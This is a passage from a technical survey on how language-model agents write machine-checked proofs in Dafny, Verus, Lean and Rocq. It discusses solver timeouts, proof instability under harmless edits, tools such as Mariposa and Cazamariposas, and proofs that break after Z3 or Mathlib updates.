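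Mixing integers with machine words is hard too. One example in the guide is proving that clearing the lowest bit of a 32-bit word never makes it larger. Dafny proves this easily if the word is a bit vector (a fixed-length string of bits) throughout. If the word starts as an integer and the proof converts it, the solver needs about seven times the resources. If the proof also converts the result back to an integer, Dafny can't prove it.

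### Three failures that look alike

With a depth limit of 3, the solver returns "unknown" for both claims about `f`, but they need different repairs. `f(3) ≥ 10` is false, so the model should withdraw it. `f(100) ≥ 0` is true but needs a hint, such as a lemma, proved by induction, that `f(n) > 0` for all `n ≥ 0`. If the limit is high and the second assumption produces too many instances for the search to handle, the model should hide that assumption rather than add more facts, which may make the problem worse.

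Dafny's error messages only partly separate these cases. When the solver gives up on a condition, Dafny reports where the condition is and what it was trying to prove. It does this both when the claim is false and when the claim only lacks a hint. When the solver times out, Dafny by default identifies only the method or lemma, which may contain hundreds of conditions.

A timeout is also weak evidence that a claim is hard. *Quokka* (2025), which used language models to propose loop invariants, reports a manual review of 50 timeouts. In some cases the invariant was correct and trivial, such as `c == y`, but the solver couldn't finish. In others the model had restated the final assertion in a slightly different form, which left the solver with the same problem.

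A timeout also does not show that the claim is true. Wesselink and colleagues found seven failures in their Dafny proofs that persisted after they had tried every technique for reducing the solver's work, and all seven statements turned out to be false.

### What a failed tactic leaves behind

In Lean, a missing step is usually easier to see. Suppose that a model proving the upper-bound theorem forgets to apply the induction hypothesis and calls `omega` too early. Lean reports the failure at that line, and the proof state still contains the relevant facts:

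```
ih : y ∈ xs → y ≤ upperBound xs
ht : y ∈ xs
⊢ y ≤ max x (upperBound xs)
```

The call fails because `omega` can't use facts about list membership. But the model can infer from the proof state that `ht` is exactly the condition `ih` requires, and that applying `ih` to `ht` would give `omega` the missing fact. The Verus assertion `s[3] % 2 == 0` failed for much the same reason, but its error identifies the assertion, not the unused assumption.

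A precise goal can still mislead the model if the theorem is false. Suppose the model tries to prove that `upperBound l` is a member of `l` when `l` isn't empty. For a list with one element `x`, the remaining goal is `max x 0 = x`, with no facts about `x` in the context. This goal is false when `x` is −1, so no lemma can prove it. But it looks like a small gap in the arithmetic, and a model could make many attempts to find the right lemma.

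In Fang and Xiong's system, after a fixed number of failed repairs, the agent stops changing the proof and checks the theorem, the function and the type definitions against the original requirement. If one of them is wrong, the agent rewrites it before trying another proof.

Proof states can also be too large to be useful. In *Schwarz*, Ke, Wu and Li (2026) criticise tools that translate C programs into Rocq goals, because the translation surrounds each goal with a long context and low-level axioms. Changing an early lemma can also mean recompiling and replaying much of the proof. One such system, AutoRocq, gives its agent Rocq's proof states. It solved 45 of 112 C programs in their comparison, while their own solver-based system solved 106. The two systems differ in far more than their feedback, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of proof states, but it shows that having them doesn't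 guarantee success.

Tactics can also time out. Lean stops a proof step that exceeds a set amount of work, though the timeout error at least shows which step was responsible.

### The RISC-V interpreter

Fang and Xiong gave an AI agent the same project twice, once with Rocq and once with Dafny. The project was an interpreter for the 47 instructions of RV32I, the 32-bit base of the open RISC-V instruction set.

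Claude Opus 4.7 did all the work through the Cursor coding agent, with a limit of 30 minutes. For each instruction, it received a passage from the RISC-V manual, turned it into a plan, wrote the function and the formal properties, and proved the properties. When Rocq rejected a proof, the agent received the error and the proof state. No person reviewed or edited anything after the start.

The JALR instruction jumps to an address computed from a register and an offset, and saves the address of the following instruction so that the program can return. For this instruction, the agent had to prove that the saved address is correct, that the jump goes to the right place, that the lowest bit of the new address is zero, and that memory and all other registers stay unchanged. Some properties covered the whole interpreter, for example that register 0 always reads as zero.

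The Rocq run finished within the 30 minutes and used about 21 million tokens. It produced 1,859 lines of Rocq, of which 116 define types, 821 define functions, and 922 contain the properties and their proofs. A separate tool translated the functions into 2,848 lines of C++, and the agent added 88 lines to connect them to the outside world.

The resulting interpreter passed all 265 tests that a model had written for it. It also ran for 12 hours on 98.2 million automatically generated inputs without crashing or hanging. These tests matter because the agent itself chose which properties to prove, the 88 connecting lines are unverified, and the guarantee for the C++ code depends on a correct translation.

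For the Dafny run, Fang and Xiong kept the task, model and time limit but changed the planning step to produce Dafny types and templates for preconditions and postconditions. The agent wrote 2,070 lines in 30 minutes but didn't finish verifying them. Fang and Xiong report that the solver repeatedly timed out without giving useful information about the cause. The agent tried different conditions, which led to more timeouts. In the Rocq run, a failed tactic showed which subgoal was still open, so the agent could work on that subgoal.

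This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. Fang and Xiong report one run in each language, on one task, with a workflow they designed for interactive provers. They didn't test the Rocq agent without proof states or the Dafny agent with more detailed errors. Each timeout also used up part of the 30 minutes, so a longer time limit might have changed the result.

The task may also have been unusually hard for Dafny's solver. A processor's instructions treat the same word sometimes as a number and sometimes as a row of bits. JALR, for example, clears the lowest bit of a 32-bit word, which is also the operation in the Dafny guide's example. The Rocq version used ordinary integers and kept them within 32 bits by taking remainders. Fang and Xiong don't report how the Dafny code represented words, but if it converted between integers and bit vectors, the conversions could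 have caused many of the timeouts.

Fang and Xiong say in their introduction that they don't claim one verifier is better in all settings, but in summarizing their comparison they call Rocq "better suited to LLM-agent-driven development" than solver-based approaches. Their comparison covers one task, which can't support the broader claim. On the AlgoVeri benchmark, Zhao and colleagues found that repair ran more smoothly in Dafny.

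### Getting more information from the solver

A model with the right tools can get much of the missing information. The simplest source is the location in an ordinary Dafny error. *Laurel* (2024) uses the failed condition, and the program branch if Dafny identifies it, to work out where an assertion may be missing, then prompts a model to write one there. *DAISY* (2025) extends the approach to programs that lack several assertions. It finds likely places using the verifier's messages, a model's predictions, or both. The added assertions help when Dafny needs a hint to prove a true claim, but they can't make a false claim provable.

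A model can find false claims by looking for counterexamples. In *ExVerus* (2026), the model writes a solver query that searches for concrete values that break a failed Verus proof. It may assume an array of a particular length, for example, so that the query needs no "for all" statement and is easier to solve. The model then uses the counterexample to repair the proof, and Verus checks the result. The system cost an average of $0.04 per task and ran more than four times as fast as the best earlier system.

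Wesselink and colleagues used ordinary program runs for the same purpose. Their checker executes a Python version of the algorithm on random inputs and reports any proposed invariant that is false at some point. To find invariants that hold on every real run but are too weak, it takes a state from a real run, alters it in a way that still satisfies the invariant, and executes the loop body. If the invariant no longer holds afterwards, the model has to strengthen it. These tests can't prove an invariant, but they save the model from trying to prove one that can't work.

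A third approach is to split the proof. Dafny normally combines all the conditions in a method or lemma into one query, which is usually fast but makes a timeout hard to trace. The `{:isolate_assertions}` attribute gives each condition its own query, so each can succeed, fail or time out separately. Claude used this attribute often in Wesselink and colleagues' proofs. For one version of the Bron–Kerbosch algorithm, which finds groups of mutually connected points in a graph, isolation cut the solver's work by about 95%. But verification of the main method of Borůvka's algorithm ran out of memory under isolation until Claude hid some of the facts from the solver.

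*Synthesizing Proofs Using Proof Sharding and Exploration* (Vakil Ghahani and Kapritsos, 2026) automates the splitting without a language model. Its tool, ProofSaX, breaks a failing Dafny lemma into smaller cases. For the cases that still fail, it tries common kinds of annotation, such as a term that matches a pattern or a call to another lemma. It found the last missing annotation in 86 of 103 proofs about distributed systems, taking between one minute and two hours.

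Ke and colleagues provide the best evidence that splitting a proof into smaller queries helps a model. Their system, Schwarz, verifies C programs and Rust programs written for Verus, with GPT-5.5 as the agent. When the solver times out, the agent receives the query for the condition that failed and can propose an intermediate lemma. The checker first tests whether the condition follows from the lemma, then requires a proof of the lemma. Most of these small queries have a limit of 10 to 20 seconds, because a longer wait delays the next attempt without revealing why the query failed.

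Schwarz solved 92.7% of 1,475 tasks. Removing the local lemmas lowered its success rate to 77.7% overall, and from 95.5% to 81.8% on the 313 Verus tasks. Since the agent and the rest of the system stayed the same, much of the difficulty seems to have come from poor access to the solver's failures.

Solver failures are easier to compare under a resource limit than under a time limit, because whether a proof times out depends on the computer's speed and what else it is running. Z3 can instead count its work in resource units, and the same version on the same platform gives the same count each time. The documentation for Darum, a tool for analysing how much work Dafny's verification takes, describes "out of resources" as a more precise equivalent of a timeout. Dafny's *What is brittleness?* (2023) suggests aiming for less than about 200,000 units per definition. A model can use these counts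 to check whether an edit reduced the work a proof takes, although the count alone doesn't explain why the proof took so much work.

For that, a model needs a record of what the solver did. Shah and colleagues point to two tools, the Axiom Profiler and SMTScope, which analyse the instances Z3 creates and can reveal matching loops. In the example with `f`, such a record would show that each new term came from the one before. Wesselink and colleagues gave Claude similar diagnostics, along with resource counts for individual parts of a proof.

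Their experience suggests that these measurements matter. Work on several algorithms, including Borůvka's, had stalled for weeks and resumed after they added tools for diagnosing and reducing the solver's work. But they didn't test the tools separately from the rest of their workflow, so it's unclear how much of the progress came from better feedback.

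## Instability: when a harmless edit breaks a solver-backed proof

In Dafny, Verus or F*, renaming a variable can cause the solver to time out on a proof that previously took seconds, even though the new name doesn't affect whether the program meets its specification. Researchers call this instability, or brittleness. It can make a proof that used to work fail, even if the author hasn't touched it. It doesn't produce false proofs, because if a sound solver returns "unsatisfiable" for one version of a query, the claim is true in every equivalent version.

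Lean proofs are less vulnerable to edits of this kind. Variable names do not affect the kernel's check. Renaming a hypothesis can break a tactic that refers to it, but the error then points to the missing name.

### Sets of equivalent queries

The solver's query for the upper-bound loop reduced to four formulas, (A) to (D). Reordering them as (D), (B), (A), (C) or renaming `ub` to `best` throughout leaves the problem the same. One can also keep the text as it is and change the solver's random seed, a number that determines some of its arbitrary choices.

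*Mariposa* (Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues, 2023) defines instability in terms of these three changes. The first two resemble programmers' everyday edits. Moving a lemma within a file roughly reorders the formulas in the query, and renaming a method roughly renames symbols in the query. Making one kind of change in every possible way produces a set of equivalent queries, called mutants, which includes the original. These sets are usually enormous. A query with 100 assertions has 100! orderings, or about 9 × 10^157.

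Let *r* be the share of these mutants that the solver proves within the time limit. The query is then

- unsolvable if *r* is below 5%,
- unstable if *r* is at least 5% but below 95%,
- stable if *r* is 95% or more.

Running all 10^157 queries is impossible, so the Mariposa tool estimates *r* from a sample of 60 mutants for each kind of change. If *r* were 95%, all 60 mutants would succeed less than 5% of the time (0.95^60 ≈ 0.046), so 60 successes are good evidence of stability. Mariposa applies a statistical test at 95% confidence and reports "inconclusive" when the sample doesn't support a verdict. If reordering, renaming and reseeding lead to different conclusive verdicts, it classifies the query as unstable.

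As an exception, Mariposa doesn't classify a query as unstable if its successful mutants take, on average, 80% or more of the time limit. If they average 55 seconds with a 60-second limit, for example, the failures may only mean that the query needs slightly more time.

Reordering can matter this much because solvers constantly choose between options that look equally good. Amrollahi, Preiner and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards SMT Solver Stability via Input Normalization* that solvers typically break such ties by the order in which formulas and declarations appear. A new order can change the first case split, which produces different terms that match different patterns. Since the search can grow exponentially, the solver may finish within a second with one order and time out with another.

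### Results from finished projects

Zhou and colleagues collected 17,043 queries from six verified systems. Komodo is a security hypervisor, VeriBetrKV a key-value store, DICE* a boot protocol, and vWasm a compiler that isolates WebAssembly code. The total is six because two of these four have two versions each. With a 60-second limit and the newest Z3 at the time, 453 queries, or just over 2.6%, were unstable.

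| Project | Written in | Queries | Unstable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Komodo | Dafny | 2,054 | 103 | 5.0% |
| Komodo, partial rewrite | Serval | 773 | 4 | 0.5% |
| VeriBetrKV | Dafny | 5,325 | 155 | 2.9% |
| VeriBetrKV, second version | Dafny with linear types | 5,600 | 175 | 3.1% |
| DICE* | F* | 1,536 | 12 | 0.8% |
| vWasm | F* | 1,755 | 4 | 0.2% |

The two versions of Komodo differ tenfold in instability. Serval restricts its users to a decidable part of logic, in which loops and recursive functions must have fixed bounds, which may explain some of the difference. The Serval version also has fewer features, but leaving out the queries for one large missing feature lowers the Dafny version's figure only to 4.3%. The second version of VeriBetrKV uses linear types, which simplify reasoning about memory. Its developers had reported faster queries, but the queries weren't noticeably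 more stable.

A longer time limit doesn't reduce instability much. Raising it to 150 seconds on two of the Dafny projects left fewer queries unsolvable, but the share of unstable ones stayed about the same.

The three kinds of change also expose different unstable queries. Of the unstable queries in the Dafny version of Komodo, 36.9% were unstable only under reordering, 6.8% only under renaming and 3.9% only under new seeds. A check that varies only the seed therefore misses more than 40% of them.

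Verus projects have a lower rate of unstable queries. Zhou, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Cazamariposas*, applied the Mariposa test to ten of them and found 70 out of 7,584 queries unstable, or about 1%. This doesn't show that Verus is more stable than Dafny, because the projects were different, the version of Z3 was newer and the time limit was 10 seconds instead of 60.

All these figures probably understate how much instability people encounter while they work, because the researchers tested finished projects, whose developers had usually already repaired the most troublesome proofs.

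### Measuring the spread of running times

A query's success rate depends on the time limit. Suppose that nine of a query's ten mutants take 2 seconds each and the other takes 40 seconds. With a 60-second limit, all ten succeed and the query looks stable. With a 10-second limit, the success rate is 90%, which falls in the unstable range, although ten mutants are too few for Mariposa's test to be conclusive.

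Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026), in *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, measure the spread of the running times instead. They use the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation σ divided by the mean μ:

CV = σ / μ

In the example, the mean is (9 × 2 + 40) / 10 = 5.8 seconds and the standard deviation is 11.4 seconds, so the coefficient is 1.97. If every mutant took ten times as long, the mean and standard deviation would both grow tenfold and the coefficient would stay at 1.97. A query therefore doesn't count as unstable merely because it is slow.

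Evans and colleagues call a query unstable if the 95% confidence interval for its coefficient lies at or above 1, a threshold they admit is arbitrary. They find the interval by repeatedly resampling the measured times with replacement and computing each sample's coefficient. Ten mutants would be too few here as well. About 35% of the samples would miss the 40-second run (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35) and have a coefficient of 0, so the interval would start at 0. With 100 mutants in the same proportions, the query would count as unstable.

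The coefficient requires a running time for every mutant. When some mutants time out, the researchers use success rates instead, with the same 5% and 95% thresholds as Mariposa.

Evans and colleagues tested Z3 and cvc5 by changing only the order of the assertions in each query. The queries came from bounded model checking, which searches a finite model of a program for errors, symbolic execution, which follows a program's paths with unknown inputs, and the annual competition for SMT solvers. Z3 was unstable on 8% of randomly chosen model-checking queries and on 29% of those picked because at least one solver had timed out on them. For symbolic execution, the corresponding rates were 0% and 1%. The study did not include Dafny or Verus proofs, so these rates don't apply to them. But among queries whose reordered versions all finished, those that took longer on average also varied more in relative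 terms, which is a reason to be wary of slow proofs.

Amrollahi and colleagues use a third measure, which describes a whole project. They make ten mutants of every query, one for each of ten seeds, and compute the project's total penalised running time for each seed. A solved query adds its running time to the total, and an unsolved one adds twice the time limit, so with a 60-second limit it adds 120 seconds. The measure is the median absolute deviation of the ten totals, which is the median distance of the totals from their own median.

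A team can use the deviation across the ten totals to estimate how much its overnight verification run is likely to vary, but this measure can hide unstable queries. If one query fails under the odd-numbered seeds and a similar one fails under the even-numbered seeds, all ten totals are the same and the deviation is zero.

### Small risks in large projects

In *Instability Track for SMT-COMP*, Shah, Zhou and colleagues (2025) call instability rates of 1% and 2.6% worrying because large projects generate many thousands of queries. They want the solver competition to reward stability.

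Suppose an edit affects 1,000 queries, each with an independent 0.5% risk of failing afterwards. The probability that all of them still pass is 0.995^1000, or about 0.7%, and on average five fail. With 100 queries, the probability that all pass is about 61%.

The 0.5% is an assumption, which would hold if 2.5% of queries were unstable and each of those failed one time in five. Real failures are unlikely to be independent, because one troublesome definition can appear in many queries. Failures would then cluster, so more edits would break nothing and some would break many proofs. Many edits also affect far fewer queries than assumed here. Still, whoever makes the edit may have to repair proofs they didn't write and don't understand. In a team, some failures appear only after two people merge their changes.

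### Facts the proof doesn't need

A query includes the claim, the loop invariant, and a long prelude of axioms and definitions from other parts of the program. When a solver returns "unsatisfiable", it can usually also report an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the formulas that is enough for the contradiction. *Context Pruning for More Robust SMT-based Program Verification* (Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues, 2024) compared these cores with the full queries from five of the Mariposa projects. In the typical query, between 96% and 99.9% of the formulas were not in the core.

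They then ran the cores alone through the Mariposa test. Of the 545 unstable queries, 78.3% became stable, and 99.5% of the already stable queries stayed stable. Most instability in these projects therefore seems to come from the solver searching through facts that are irrelevant to the claim.

The core becomes available only after a successful proof, so Shake, the tool that Zhou and colleagues built, estimates relevance from the symbols in each formula. Suppose the claim mentions `total`, one fact relates `total` to `sum`, another relates `sum` to `length`, and a third is about `encrypt`. The first fact shares `total` with the claim, so its distance is 1. The second shares `sum` with the first, so its distance is 2. Nothing connects the claim to `encrypt`, so Shake removes the third fact. Shake reaches a "for all" statement only after reaching every symbol in one of the statement's patterns,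 because the solver couldn't use the statement before then.

To remove more, Shake needs a distance limit. The researchers took it from the core of an earlier successful proof, assuming that a small edit leaves the distances unchanged. With this limit, Shake stabilised 29.7% of the unstable queries on Z3 and 41.3% on cvc5. The two figures aren't comparable, because the researchers left out the many original queries that cvc5 could not solve. With Shake, Z3 solved only 0.2% fewer queries overall.

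Shake did much worse on DICE*, where it stabilised only 5% of the unstable queries. F* uses a few symbols in nearly every formula, so almost everything seems related to the claim. Ignoring the most frequent symbols improved the result about sixfold. A more basic limitation for a model is that Shake needs an earlier proof. It can help keep a finished proof working through later edits, but a model writing a new proof has no earlier core.

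### Finding the formula at fault

Cazamariposas starts from a query that is already unstable. Such a query has some mutants that succeed and others that fail, and the tool compares one of each:

1. It records which instances of each "for all" formula the solver created in the failed run, and which ones the successful proof used.
2. If the failed run ended quickly with "unknown", it looks for formulas whose instances appear in the proof but not in the failed run. If the run timed out, it looks for formulas that set off large numbers of instances the proof didn't use.
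3. It changes the query. It may add the missing instances, delete a formula, or replace a formula with just the instances from the successful proof.
4. It runs the Mariposa test on the new query and proposes the change if the query is now stable.

None of these changes can make a false claim provable, because they only remove assumptions or add consequences of assumptions already present.

The division into quick "unknown" answers and timeouts fits the data well. About 43% of the failed Verus runs ended within 1 second, hardly any ended between 1 and 10 seconds, and the rest ran to the time limit. On the Dafny and F* queries, the solver created a median of 4,587 instances before a quick "unknown" and 270,396 before a timeout. Adding a hint is therefore probably the right fix for a quick "unknown", while a timeout probably requires hiding something from the solver.

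Zhou and colleagues tested Cazamariposas on 615 unstable queries and stabilised 431 of them, or 70%. Changing a single formula was enough for 375 of these, even though the typical query that timed out in the Dafny and F* projects contained about 6,000 quantified formulas.

The Verus lemma `lemma_from_after` shows why people find such repairs hard. It was unstable even though its developer had already given it a separate query, a common remedy in Verus. Its file defined six functions and imported 27 other packages. Cazamariposas traced the instability to one function in an unrelated package, and hiding that function's definition stabilised the proof. A second lemma, about a buffer, needed the opposite treatment. Z3 kept failing to connect Verus' own division function with Z3's built-in one, and adding a single instance of the axiom that links them fixed the proof.

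The tool changes the solver's query, not the Dafny or Verus source. Most of its repairs can be written in the source, for example by hiding a definition or asserting an instance, but some formulas come from the language itself and have no counterpart there. Zhou and colleagues leave automatic translation into source edits to future work. An agent could plausibly do the translation, since the diagnosis already includes the formula and the change.

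### Putting equivalent queries into one form

Reordering and renaming could not break a proof if every mutant were converted to the same text before it reached the solver. Amrollahi and colleagues prove that a perfect procedure for this exists but is at least as hard as deciding whether two graphs have the same structure, a problem with no known fast general solution. They therefore use an approximation that replaces the names in each formula with placeholders, sorts the formulas by the result, renames all symbols in order of appearance, and sorts again.

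On the Dafny projects, ten mutants still produced ten different texts, but these shared 82% to 88% of their lines, up from under 1%. The deviation of the penalised running time fell in every project. It dropped from 414 to 169 seconds in the first version of VeriBetrKV, but only from 559 to 545 seconds in DICE*.

The method looks worse when measured by the number of unstable queries. The *Cazamariposas* paper reports that normalisation lowered instability by 20% on one Mariposa project, raised it by 76% on another, and raised it by 4% overall. Both results can be true, since a project's total running time can become steadier while more of its queries become unstable. The count of unstable queries is more useful for someone who wants each proof to still pass after the next edit.

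### What authors can do in the source

Hiding definitions and passing on single facts through short lemmas, which cured the timeouts in the Lengauer–Tarjan proof, is a common way to keep Dafny queries small. The author marks a definition as opaque and reveals it only where a proof needs it:

```dafny
opaque predicate Sorted(s: seq<int>) {
  forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |s| ==> s[i] <= s[j]
}

lemma FirstIsSmallest(s: seq<int>, k: int)
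  requires Sorted(s) && 0 <= k < |s|
  ensures s[0] <= s[k]
{
  reveal Sorted();
}
```

The body of `Sorted` compares two elements, so the solver can instantiate it for every pair of elements in the query. With 20 elements, that is up to 400 instances. Inside the lemma, there are few elements to match. A long method that calls `FirstIsSmallest` gets the one inequality it needs, while the definition stays hidden.

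The best evidence for such discipline comes from vWasm, the most stable project in the Mariposa study. Its developers told Zhou and colleagues that they had switched off Z3's nonlinear arithmetic, limited how far it unrolled recursive functions, avoided lemmas that apply everywhere, used few quantifiers and picked their patterns by hand. For the hardest proofs, they used F*'s tactics to simplify terms before passing them to the solver. Few projects can do that much manual work. The evidence is also limited because vWasm is a single project and nobody measured what each habit contributed.

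Verus lets users control more finely which general facts the solver can use. An author can mark a proved lemma with `broadcast`, and `broadcast use` then makes it available as a "for all" fact in one module, one function or one part of a proof. After a successful proof, Verus can report which of these facts the solver probably used, so the author can drop the others. Bai, Hawblitzel and Lattuada (2025) describe this as a way to tune automation in *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification*. With more facts available, the author has fewer hints to write, but the solver has a larger search.

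To measure the trade-off, they took 49 facts about sequences, sets and similar types that Dafny always includes but Verus leaves out by default, and enabled them throughout four Verus projects. The proofs then needed 2.0% to 8.6% fewer assertions. However, about 2% of the functions took twice as long to verify, and the worst case in each project took 3 to 19 times as long.

In a second experiment, Bai and colleagues let Verus use every reasonable pattern for the quantified statements in IronKV, a key-value store. This made 12.3% of the assertions unnecessary and broke only one proof. In the larger projects, the same setting caused many failures.

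In these experiments, Bai and colleagues measured assertions and running time but didn't run the Mariposa test for instability. The results with unsatisfiable cores suggest that a smaller set of facts probably also makes proofs more stable. The reduction in assertions was modest, so a Verus author seems to lose little by starting with few facts and adding others where a proof needs them.

### Faults in the solver itself

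These remedies treat instability as an unavoidable result of automatic search. In *A Conjecture Regarding SMT Instability*, Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues (2025) suspect that much of it comes from ordinary engineering faults. They traced 11 unstable queries by hand, spending several working days on each, and found a fixable cause every time.

Six of the queries ran into bugs in Z3, which have been repaired. Two needed a different setting. One of these came from a Dafny lemma that only states the values of seven powers of two, such as 2^64. Depending on the seed, Z3 quickly proved it or quickly gave up, and raising one threshold for creating quantifier instances made the proof reliable. The last three came from a misunderstanding about patterns. Z3 ignores terms it classifies as irrelevant to the current case, so a pattern may fail to match a term that appears in the query.

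The sample doesn't show how common such causes are, because Cebeci and colleagues chose queries that had puzzled them, queries that users had reported, and some of the simpler ones from Mariposa. But the cases do show a gap in the success-rate measure, because a proof can fail under every reordering and renaming and still need only a small correction. Mariposa classed five of the 11 as unsolvable because none of their mutants succeeded. For three of those, every mutant timed out after 60 seconds, yet the repaired solver needed less than a second.

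### Proofs that a model writes

None of these studies gives a separate instability rate for proofs written by language models. There is some reason to expect a higher one, because people tend to repair proofs that keep breaking, while a model that stops at the first accepted proof stops before any later breakage can show up.

Retrying makes an agent more likely to get an unstable proof accepted by luck. If a proof succeeds in only 20% of its equivalent forms, an agent that makes ten independent attempts by renaming variables and moving assertions has an 89% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8^10). The accepted proof is valid, but the next harmless edit has an 80% chance of breaking it. The agent may also conclude that its last edit supplied a missing fact, when the edit only changed the order of the solver's search.

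The same effect can add noise to training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. If the reward is the verifier's acceptance, two answers that differ only in a variable's name can receive different rewards. If a correct proof succeeds in 80% of its forms, one answer in five gets no reward. These errors are all false rejections, since a sound solver never accepts a false claim. They may also fall mostly on hard problems, where successes are already rare, if the link Evans and colleagues found between slowness and variation also holds for program proofs.

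An agent can check an accepted proof several times in case it passed by luck. Dafny and F* both have options that repeat a query with different seeds and count the failures, and Dafny's option now also reorders and renames parts of the query. The fuller check is preferable because many unstable queries in Komodo showed up only under reordering.

A few runs catch only the most unstable proofs. A proof that succeeds half the time has a 3% chance of passing five runs in a row, but one that succeeds 80% of the time has a 33% chance. Twenty runs reduce that 33% to about 1%. The full Mariposa test uses 180 mutants, which at 2 seconds each takes six minutes for one query and 100 hours of computing for a thousand. An agent could save that test for slow proofs and for lemmas that many others depend on, though quick proofs can be unstable too.

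Removing assertions that look redundant can make a proof less stable. Models tend to leave surplus assertions behind, as the study of 110 Dafny programs found, and so do people. Bai and colleagues could delete more than half of the assertions in each of their four Verus projects without breaking the proof. But a deletion tool keeps only the assertions needed for one version of the query. The solver may need one of the deleted assertions after a reordering, so an agent that shortens a proof should repeat the stability check afterwards.

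## Proofs that stop checking after a software update

A proof can stop checking without being edited, because the solver, the library or the language has changed. This differs from instability, where a harmless edit breaks a proof while the software stays the same. The two problems overlap in Dafny, Verus and F*, since a new version of Z3 may try cases in a different order, much as it would if the query were reordered. Lean, Rocq and Isabelle proofs withstand harmless edits fairly well, but updates often break them because the proofs refer by name to lemmas that other people maintain.

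### New versions of Z3

For the Mariposa study, Zhou and colleagues tested their six projects on eight versions of Z3, released between October 2015 and January 2023. Most queries were stable under every version, but all the Dafny projects became less stable under newer versions. The F* project vWasm and the Serval version of Komodo had few unstable queries throughout.

The largest change came between Z3 4.8.5 (June 2019) and 4.8.8 (May 2020), when 285 queries (1.7%) across the six projects went from stable to unstable. The researchers looked for the cause by bisection, repeatedly testing the midpoint between a good version and a bad one to halve the range containing the fault. Of the 1,453 commits (recorded changes to the source code) in that period, two accounted for 192 of the 285 queries. One commit added 18 lines and deleted 3, and the other added 8 and deleted 2. Both changed how Z3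 orders the parts of an "or" statement, though the order doesn't affect the statement's meaning. Z3's developers independently traced failures in F* projects to the same two commits and have since merged a fix.

Some teams avoid such trouble by not upgrading. When the study appeared in 2023, F* still used Z3 4.8.5, which was about four years old, and Dafny had stopped using it only that year. More recently, Shah and colleagues report that when Verus replaced Z3 4.12.5 with 4.16.0, some proofs stopped working in its standard library, its test suite and six projects that depend on Verus. But a team that stays on one version soon falls behind. The Z3 Theorem Prover Project's package page, *an efficient SMT solver library*, lists 13 releases between 7 February and 11 November 2026.

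Keeping Z3 fixed reduces the risk that a proof will stop checking, but a new version of Dafny or Verus may still translate the same program into a different query.

### How much finished proofs depend on Z3

Switching solvers is a harsher test than upgrading Z3. When Zhou and colleagues tried cvc5, it couldn't parse the Dafny and F* queries because they used syntax specific to Z3. After the researchers converted the queries, cvc5 solved only about 14% of those from the Dafny version of Komodo.

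In their evaluation of Sundance, Shah and colleagues got better results with a newer version of cvc5 and settings that its developers recommended. They also included Alt-Ergo, another solver designed for program verification. All the queries came from projects that Z3 had already verified, and they left out queries that needed features Sundance lacks, such as nonlinear arithmetic. The table gives the share of queries each solver proved within 60 seconds. The Verus column covers the queries held out during Sundance's development.

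| Solver | Verus (4,086 queries) | Dafny (11,674) | F* (3,195) |
|---|---|---|---|
| cvc5, producing proofs | 95.3% | 69.8% | 54.9% |
| Alt-Ergo | 82.8% | 70.4% | 59.3% |
| Sundance, producing proofs | 90.2% | 73.7% | 56.7% |
| Z3, producing proofs | 97.7% | 66.5% | 97.7% |
| Z3, without proofs | 99.8% | 98.0% | 97.8% |

A selection effect favours Z3 in these figures, so they don't show that it is the better solver. A developer whose proof fails in Z3 adds hints or rewrites it until Z3 accepts it, so a finished project contains almost only queries that Z3 can solve. Suppose two equally good solvers, A and B, each prove 80% of a project's first drafts but fail on different ones. If the developer uses A and repairs every draft that A rejects, A ends up proving all of them, while B still fails on some that A accepted unchanged. The verifiers' developers have also tuned their translations, patterns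 and settings to Z3.

The table is more useful as a measure of how much these proofs depend on Z3. A team that replaced Z3 with one of the other three solvers would have to repair 26% to 30% of these Dafny queries and 41% to 45% of the F* queries. Some of the Dafny failures may come from requiring solvers to output proofs, which slows them down and cut Z3's own score to 66.5%. But that can't explain all of the failures, because Alt-Ergo produced no proofs and still failed to solve almost 30% of the queries.

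Most of the F* loss comes from one project, DICE*, whose median query is 14 megabytes. cvc5 solved 9.0% of the DICE* queries, while Z3 solved 96.8%. On vWasm, the other F* project, cvc5 solved 96.4%, close to Z3's 98.8%. The habits that kept vWasm stable across Z3 versions may also have made it easier for other solvers, although this evidence again comes from one project.

Shah and colleagues ran Z3 5.3.0, which is much newer than the versions used to develop the Dafny projects. It failed on 2% of the Dafny queries, or about 230. This gives a rough idea of how often a solver upgrade breaks proofs, although the time limit may have caused some of the failures.

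### How an update breaks a Lean proof

The Lean proof of the upper bound contains the line `rw [List.mem_cons] at h`. If the library's maintainers renamed `List.mem_cons` and dropped the old name, Lean would report an unknown name and reject the proof, even though the mathematics hadn't changed.

Such breaks are common but usually easy to fix. In *Growing Mathlib*, Baanen, Ballard and colleagues (2025) report that the vast majority of adjustments to new versions deal with renamed theorems or definitions, renamed files and superficial changes of syntax. When Mathlib's contributors rename a theorem, they keep the old name working for several months, with a warning that gives the new one.

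A changed definition can take more work to repair. If a library's maintainers replace the definition of "sorted" with an equivalent one, a proof that unfolds the definition gets a different goal, and the steps that follow may no longer work.

An update can also change how automated tactics behave. The tactic `simp` simplifies a goal using all the lemmas that the library has marked for this purpose. Suppose `simp` leaves a goal containing `a + b`, and the next line, `rw [Nat.add_comm a b]`, changes this to `b + a`. If an update gives `simp` a new lemma that cancels `b` from both sides, the goal no longer contains `a + b`, and `rw` fails even though `simp` has improved.

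Baanen and colleagues call tactics like `simp` flexible and tactics like `rw` rigid. An automatic check in Mathlib warns authors when a rigid tactic works on the output of a flexible one. The check exempts tactics with more predictable output, such as `ring`. Authors can also restrict `simp`. The upper-bound proof uses `simp only [upperBound]`, which applies only the named definition, so new lemmas elsewhere in the library don't affect it.

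Occasionally an update changes the whole language. Lean 4 is generally incompatible with Lean 3, and porting Mathlib's more than half a million lines was a massive undertaking, according to *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering* (2025). The paper also shows o3-mini, an OpenAI model, answering a Lean 4 problem in Lean 3 syntax. Newer models have the same difficulty on a smaller scale, because Mathlib changes almost weekly and a model has learned only the versions in its training data. *Lean Refactor* (Lu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes models that keep using outdated tactics and lemmas that no longer exist.

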